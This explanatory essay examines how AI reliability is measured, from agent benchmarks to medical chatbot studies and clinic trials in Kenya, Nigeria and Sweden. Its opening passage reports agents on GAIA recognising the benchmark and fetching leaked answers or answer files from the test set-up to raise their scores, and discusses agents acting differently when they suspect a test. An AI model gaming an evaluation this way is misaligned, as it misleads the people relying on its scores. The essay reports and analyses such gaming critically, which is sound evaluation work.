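An agent taking GAIA can find copies of the questions and answers on the web, whereas a person who looks up a real customer's problem won't find an official solution there. When the Princeton team examined their agents' records, they found many cases of an agent going straight to a known copy. The agent had presumably recognised the benchmark, since it would have had no other reason to go there.

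Agents could also get hints from the test set-up, because some file paths contained the name "GAIA" and a folder they had access to held the correct answer. The team removed the name and the answers and blocked common online copies before producing its final results. An earlier version of the university's leaderboard had a similar problem. According to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, the team withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because its scaffold contained examples from the test.

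In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a search of the company agent's records found seven runs in which it had come across pages with material derived from GAIA. All seven were counted as correct. They account for about four percentage points of the agent's score on the 165 tasks, though it might have solved some of them without that material.

This is good evidence that being tested sometimes changes agents' behavior in a way that raises their scores. It doesn't show that agents follow rules more carefully when they suspect someone is watching, which Rabanser and colleagues didn't test. That would be more worrying for a clinic, because an agent that rarely broke rules on τ-bench might break them more often with real patients. An experimenter could test for this by giving an agent the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously invented airline, and comparing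 how often it broke the rules.

### Whether capable agents become reliable

One might object that these measurements are unnecessary because agents will become reliable once they are capable enough. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be well calibrated even if it is certain of every answer.

The formula for outcome consistency implies that an agent with average accuracy $A$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2A-1)^2$. At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so any such agent is highly consistent. At 80%, roughly what the best models in the study achieved, the minimum is only 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in consistency.

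Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. While agents still fail, it matters whether they fail on a fixed set of tasks, which users can learn to avoid, or on different tasks each time.

The newest results support the objection more than this reply suggests. When the tracker's scores are averaged over both benchmarks, the six most accurate of the 15 agents are also the six most reliable. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework to agents on CORE-Bench and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. A buyer who knew only the accuracy scores would have made a fairly good choice.

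Other parts of reliability don't follow as easily from accuracy. The agents on CORE-Bench succeeded in 93% of their runs, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. Someone who used that confidence to decide which runs to check would have checked far too many. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the 15 agents, but its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. None of the 15 is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

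In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent acting without supervision where the stakes are high would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, though they admit that they could be wrong. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't trust a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

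The accuracy an agent needs also depends on whether anyone checks its work. At 99% accuracy, an agent handling 1,000 patient messages a day would get ten wrong. That may be acceptable if a nurse reads every reply before it goes out. If the replies go straight to patients, even 99.9% accuracy would leave one wrong reply a day, and nobody would know in advance which patient would receive it.

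## Experiments with people who use the system

When a patient acts on a chatbot's reply, the outcome depends partly on what the patient typed and how they interpreted the answer. Tests of a model on its own leave out both. Many people already use chatbots this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice to patients, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, which found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

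### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios between August and October 2024 and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, according to the University of Oxford (2026), a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Each scenario described the person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and included irrelevant details that participants had to filter out.

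For each scenario, participants chose the kind of care they needed and named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice. The five options were looking after themselves at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best of the five options. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider in each case, and the researchers pooled their lists. The researchers scored the second question fairly leniently, counting an answer as right if it included at least one condition from the pooled list.

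The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant dealt with at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario for each model.

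| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

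On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models were far worse at naming relevant conditions and somewhat worse at choosing the right course of action.

Chatbot users also did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's result at more than 40%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition that a doctor would want to rule out.

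The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Choosing the right action probably matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, since a patient can get to hospital without knowing the name of what they have. The models' own advice also limited how well participants could do, because someone who followed it perfectly would still have chosen wrongly in almost half the cases.

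People who had used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. A company that relied on user satisfaction would have misjudged how much its product helped.

### Where the right answers went

The right answers disappeared in two stages, which a simple formula can separate. Write $m$ for the chance that the chatbot names a relevant condition during the conversation, $u$ for the chance that the user then gives one in the final answer, and $v$ for the chance that the user gives one when the chatbot has not. The share of right final answers is

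$$m\,u + (1-m)\,v.$$

$m$ averaged about 0.69 across the three models, down from 0.95 when the models read the scenarios themselves. Since fewer than 34.5% of final answers were right, $u$ can't have been much above one half. So the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points in getting the chatbot to name anything relevant, and by at least 34 more between its reply and the user's answer.

To see what caused the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. In the gallstones scenario, one user told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and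 one seems to have withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

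The second loss is harder to explain by missing information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. When the researchers asked users to explain their choices, one said the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

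Two participants read the same scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, but received opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces their messages, which both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One participant wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care at once. The other described a "terrible headache" without saying how it had started, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. Following that advice could be fatal for someone with this condition.

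There was some reason for the two replies to differ, because a sudden start is an important sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked whether this user's headache started suddenly, but GPT-4o's reply didn't include that question. Even without that detail, the mild reply was poor, because this user had reported a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o's reply in the other conversation had listed meningitis as a possible cause of those symptoms.

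A benchmark built on written cases would never have exposed this failure. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests start after the stage where a patient has to describe the problem, so a high score is not evidence about that stage.

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

The Oxford team also checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted their results. This makes the study one of the few direct tests of a benchmark's predictive validity. For the first, they scored the three models on the 236 MedQA exam questions they found that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios.

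The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the passing standard for people. For each model and scenario, the researchers then compared the exam score with the score of the people who had used that model on that scenario. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for the course of action. The two scores were also largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

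A lack of correlation in 30 data points is fairly weak evidence against a relationship. Only six MedQA questions were matched to tinnitus and ten to subarachnoid haemorrhage, and scores on so few questions are noisy enough to hide a real relationship. The matching was also loose, because a question could count as being about gallstones even if it mentioned them only as a wrong option.

Because the study included only three models, the comparison mostly tests whether users did better on the conditions on which a model was most accurate. It provides little evidence about whether a model with a much higher MedQA score would help users more. Testing that would require dozens of models, each with its own group of users. The study does establish that a model can pass an exam while its users get very poor results.

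The second test used simulated users, which are language models that play the person using the system. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models. They ran every combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

Simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their answers also varied much less than those of real people who used the same model on the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one.

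The simulations could not have been used to predict how the real participants would do, or even which scenarios they would find harder. For the course of action, simulated and real users' scores were weakly related across scenarios. Among GPT-4o's users the slope was 0.33, meaning that if simulated users did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real users did about three points better. The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, all three slopes were slightly below zero. Each slope is based on ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error (±0.34 for GPT-4o on conditions), so a moderate relationship remains possible.

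GPT-4o probably makes an unrealistic patient because it reads the whole scenario carefully and can't ignore its medical knowledge when instructed to. τ-bench also uses language models to simulate customers, so its scores could be too high for the same reason. The effect may be smaller in τ-bench, since an airline customer who wants an earlier flight has less to leave out than a patient with stomach pain.

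### Newer models and real symptoms

All three models in the Oxford study are now old, and OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o that the participants used. An OpenAI spokesperson said the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions, and The Star reports OpenAI's figure that they were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the 2024 models' medical knowledge was already so good that it would be hard to improve. He thought the problem was the interaction with people.

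That seems right for naming conditions, where the models alone already scored 95%. It is less convincing for choosing the course of action, where they scored only 56% and a better model could improve a lot. Some newer products have also misjudged urgency. In a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies, a result that *CARE-Bench* cites. The test used an exam format and didn't let the service ask questions, so the figure may not describe ordinary conversations.

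Better questioning could reduce the first of the two losses. The best evidence comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested a chatbot on people with real symptoms. They recruited users of the Fitbit health app in the United States, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two used questions the model chose itself.

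Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional. A list counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five entries. The versions that conducted an interview were about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. The standard questions led to a correct list in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the same model with the same kind of users did much better when it led the conversation, and exam questions would not measure that improvement.

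The researchers also had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists. Cases where only the chatbot's list contained the reported diagnosis were about two and a half times as common as cases where only the clinician's did. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask their own questions or see the patient. Only 1,228 participants, about 9% of those who completed a conversation, reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

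Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list but did not measure what users understood or did next. Their result therefore concerns only $m$ in the formula above, the chance that the chatbot names the right condition. If better questioning had raised $m$ to 0.95 in the Oxford study and users had still kept a good suggestion only half the time, about 48% of final answers would have been right, which is not far from the control group's result with search engines.

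People seem to like chatbots that ask them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asks for missing details, and preferred the second for its helpfulness and relevance. But GPT-4o's users in the Oxford study preferred chatbots too, which is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better decisions.

An earlier German trial isolated the second loss, between the advice and the decision. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people without medical training a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada. The share of right decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with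 Ada's advice and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's failure to help can't be explained by users leaving out information, because the researchers had pasted in the complete description and participants saw only the result. Either the advice was no better than participants' own judgement or they couldn't make good use of it. Ada got 19 of the 27 cases (70%) right on its own, and its users came fairly close to that accuracy. In separate interviews, Kopka and colleagues found that some people felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, so a short, definite recommendation may be easier to use than a long, knowledgeable reply.

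Another objection to the Oxford study is that its participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Someone in pain might do better than the participants, because they can describe it in their own words and answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, or worse, because they may be frightened or confused. The Oxford researchers chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend testing systems in more realistic conditions once they succeed on these.

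The participants came from an online recruitment site and earned £2.25 each, so some probably didn't try very hard. Low effort could explain part of the performance gap between the models alone and the people using them. It can't easily explain why the control group did better than those people at naming conditions, since the researchers recruited and paid both groups in the same way.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with the leading models of 2026. The closest study is a much larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which ran from April to July 2025 and compared a chatbot with an ordinary internet search. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants, but the results don't appear to be out. Until someone repeats the experiment with current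 models, it is reasonable to expect that they do better than those of 2024, but not to assume that ordinary users now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

### Doctors and radiologists with AI help

Medical knowledge helped surprisingly little in the first experiments with doctors, although it should make them better placed than the public to use a model, because they know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better than radiologists in either condition.

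*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that found much the same for written cases. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

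The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was two points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

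Later experiments have been more favourable. In a second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients described in writing. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The doctors also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Both trials used GPT-4, so a better model can't explain the improvement. GPT-4 may help more with treatment decisions than with diagnosis, but the two trials' intervals overlap, so their results may not differ.

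In *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues tested doctors working with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors made better diagnoses with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports a similar result for a rare-disease system. The system substantially improved doctors' performance, but doctors who used it still did worse than the system alone.

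*RareLens* cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, the combination tended to be less accurate than the AI alone. Combining them works best when the person and the model make different mistakes, because each can then correct some of the other's. A benchmark that scores only the model can't measure how much its mistakes overlap with a doctor's.

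Some of the largest gains come from rare diseases, where doctors have most to learn. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found improvements of 10 to 35 percentage points on diseases towards the more common end of the rare range. It also counted how often help from the AI led doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often it led them to abandon a right one. If a doctor working alone is right in a share $a$ of cases, corrects a share $c$ of the wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, and abandons a share $w$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

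$$(1-a)\,c - a\,w.$$

Suppose the AI corrects 40% of a doctor's wrong answers ($c$) and makes 10% of the right ones wrong ($w$). If the doctor alone gets 20% of rare diseases right, the AI raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the doctor alone gets about 80% of routine cases right, the AI adds nothing. Large gains on rare diseases are therefore weak evidence about routine work, where the doctor has more right answers to lose.

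These experiments don't justify replacing doctors with AI, even though the AI alone often beat doctors who had its help. Somebody had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, work that a doctor normally does and that the Oxford participants did badly. In Goh's first trial, the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, and GPT-4's advantage over unaided doctors could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The experiments with doctors also used written cases or X-ray images, so nobody's treatment depended on the answer, unlike in a trial in Kenyan clinics.

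## Trials in working clinics

In January 2025 Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave about half of its clinicians an AI tool called AI Consult. Penda had tested the tool at length, but in daily use so many clinicians sent requests at once that the advice arrived late. Penda had to rework the software until replies took less than three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so warnings about the prescription came too late. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes both problems.

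An experiment with written cases would have revealed neither, because its participants handle one case at a time with no other patients waiting. A trial in routine care tests the whole deployed system on real patients, with the clinic's own software and time pressure, and can follow the patients afterwards. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it replied quickly, although slower reasoning models do better on difficult health questions. A buyer who relied on benchmark scores might have picked a slower model whose advice arrived too late to use.

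### Why trials randomise clinicians

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult that randomly assigned clinicians to have the tool for every patient or for none. A typical drug trial randomly assigns patients, but here a clinician who had the tool for only some patients would remember its advice when treating the others, and the comparison would underestimate its effect.

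Penda's records suggest this is a real risk. During the rollout, AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians who couldn't see its warnings, so Penda could count how often each group's first entries triggered a serious warning. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits with such a warning fell from 45% to 35% in eleven weeks, while among the others it stayed between 45% and 50%. The first group had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

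A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician. Patients in the same group have something in common, such as a careless clinician, so researchers learn less from 90 patients of one clinician than from 90 patients of 90 clinicians. The trial therefore needs more patients in total than one that assigns patients individually.

### Two studies of AI Consult

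Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus an internship and see patients on their own. As they fill in a patient's electronic record, GPT-4o reviews each section and the tool shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open, and red is a pop-up warning the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

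Korom and colleagues studied the rollout itself, in which Penda randomly chose which clinicians would have the tool. They asked 108 doctors to check the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. Agweyu and colleagues began their trial four days after that study ended. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided whether treatment had failed. They counted treatment as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. In both studies, the doctors making these judgements didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

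| | Quality improvement study (Korom and colleagues) | Cluster-randomised trial (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
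| Main result (95% confidence interval) | 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) | Failure in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and personal feedback | No added incentives |

The first study rated what clinicians did or wrote (a process measure), and the second recorded what happened to patients (an outcome measure).

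It is fairly certain that the notes improved, because the trial also found an improvement. The panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

It is harder to judge how much care improved. In the first study, pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance). By the end, clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490), and a reader can mistake a fuller record for better care. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, perhaps partly because clinicians had started to write down questions they already asked.

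OpenAI funded this study, and some of its staff helped to write it. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models' ratings showed a larger benefit than the doctors' ratings did, with 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. Because AI Consult is built on a language model, clinicians who used it may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 3% rise. At first, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to about 20%, though these changes would not have affected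 GPT-4o's benchmark scores.

### What happened to the patients

In the trial, treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

The two results point in opposite directions because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of those seen without it, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for local reasons, the tool would look worse in the raw comparison than it was. Agweyu and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with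 the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. A listener would not guess that the group with the tool had eight more failures, because the decrease appears only after adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable, and Agweyu and colleagues used it in their main analysis, but an apparent benefit that depends on it deserves some caution.

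The safety results are reassuring but limited. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the tool nearly doubled the odds. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion includes a warning that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

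The panel also examined the advice behind 1,000 red warnings. It rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Both studies have financial ties to the companies involved, though the trial's ties are weaker. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of them hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool but had no role in the trial.

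### From better notes to better health

The two studies probably differ because many illnesses in primary care get better on their own, so better decisions may change outcomes only slightly. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives this explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Penda's figures support it. The first study's results imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most of those errors must have done no harm that showed up within two weeks.

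The results of the two studies may be compatible. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13%, the same proportion as treatment errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. That is an odds ratio of roughly 0.87, well inside the trial's interval. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a larger fall, from 20 to 10 per 1,000. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as death would have required more than 100,000 patients.

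Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow signal drew attention to his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. If Njeri had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14, and the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

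Advice also can't help if clinicians don't follow it. In the trial, clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of the red warnings, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought their decision about how far to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. In Penda's first study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had raised several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen. GPT-4o would have got full marks for that case on a benchmark, but the clinician may never have seen the warnings because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

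The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could share ideas, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Some of its clinicians may also have used the tool during the first study and remembered what they learned. All of this would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

A less favourable explanation is that treatment improved less than the notes did. Agweyu and colleagues checked specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic and whether adults with high blood pressure got a diagnosis and treatment. They found no clear improvement in any of these, although some of the groups were very small.

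Outcome measures also have faults, especially when they depend on what patients choose to do. In the first study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if their clinician had given them an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions could therefore look worse on this measure.

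### A second opinion from doctors who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better notes mean better decisions. The study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers have less training than doctors but are often the main source of care in rural areas.

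Each health worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Later the doctor rated the health worker's two plans, in random order and without being told which was which. Compared with the Kenyan trial, this study is a weaker test of patients' health but a stronger test of the plans, because the raters had met the patients. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and had three academic doctors rate some of the plans from the written notes alone.

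| Source of evidence | Patients | Difference with the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers themselves | 642 | Said that it helped them give better care in 95% of cases |
| Academic doctors who read the notes | 59 | Found an error in 16 percentage points fewer plans |
| Doctors who examined the patients | 450 | Found an error in 1 point fewer plans, which could be chance |
| Laboratory tests for anaemia | 449 | Plans tested 5 of the 49 people with anaemia instead of 4 |

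The academic doctors saw a clear improvement, while the doctors who had examined the patients saw almost none, even though they found an error in 64% of the original plans. The researchers had picked the 59 cases because the clinic's doctors saw serious harm or a large change between plans, so these patients were not typical. But the clinic's doctors found no significant improvement in those cases either.

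Neither group of doctors is obviously right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to act on it, and the academic doctors gave more credit for this than the clinic's doctors did. The academic doctors had more training and may have been thinking of the patient's long-term risk. The clinic's doctors had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work. They also missed things, since they ordered a test for only four of the 49 people with anaemia.

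The laboratory results, which don't depend on either group's opinion, were mixed. The model's advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but also to 27 extra anaemia tests, which found one more case. Treatment for the three conditions did not become more accurate.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. They used a second model to compare these with the doctor's plan. About 53% of the suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. Participants in the Oxford study also had difficulty choosing among a chatbot's suggestions, but the health workers were trained and had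 just examined the patient. Clinics that rely on staff to catch the model's mistakes should first test whether staff can do so.

The study took place outside malaria season, and the health workers knew their plans would not determine anyone's treatment. They might have been more selective if they had been responsible for the patients' care. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the Kenyan findings on notes, which also came from doctors who had not seen the patients.

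### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has done better in trials of a narrower task. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In standard screening, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The trial randomized women individually, which was practical because a screening centre can use either procedure for each set of images.

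Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers (confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%), compared with 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) without it. The rest were interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

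The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard because 1.18 is below 1.20. They did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the university announced fewer missed cases in its headline.

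Finding more cancers does not necessarily help more patients. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without it. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up would be needed to tell the two groups apart.

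Even so, this is much stronger evidence of benefit than there is for AI Consult. The trial was more than ten times as large, and it measured something the software directly affects. Missed cancers also tend to be found eventually, whereas a clinician's wrong choice of antibiotic may never be noticed if the infection clears up anyway.

### What carries over to another clinic

A well-run randomised trial is the best evidence that a system caused a difference, because chance makes the groups similar in other respects. But it tests one version of a system in one place. Penda's clinics are private and urban, with regular audits of their care. Before AI Consult, a reminder system and other improvements had already raised the share of care that followed guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. The same tool might do more good in a clinic with lower standards, or less in one that doesn't coach its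 staff.

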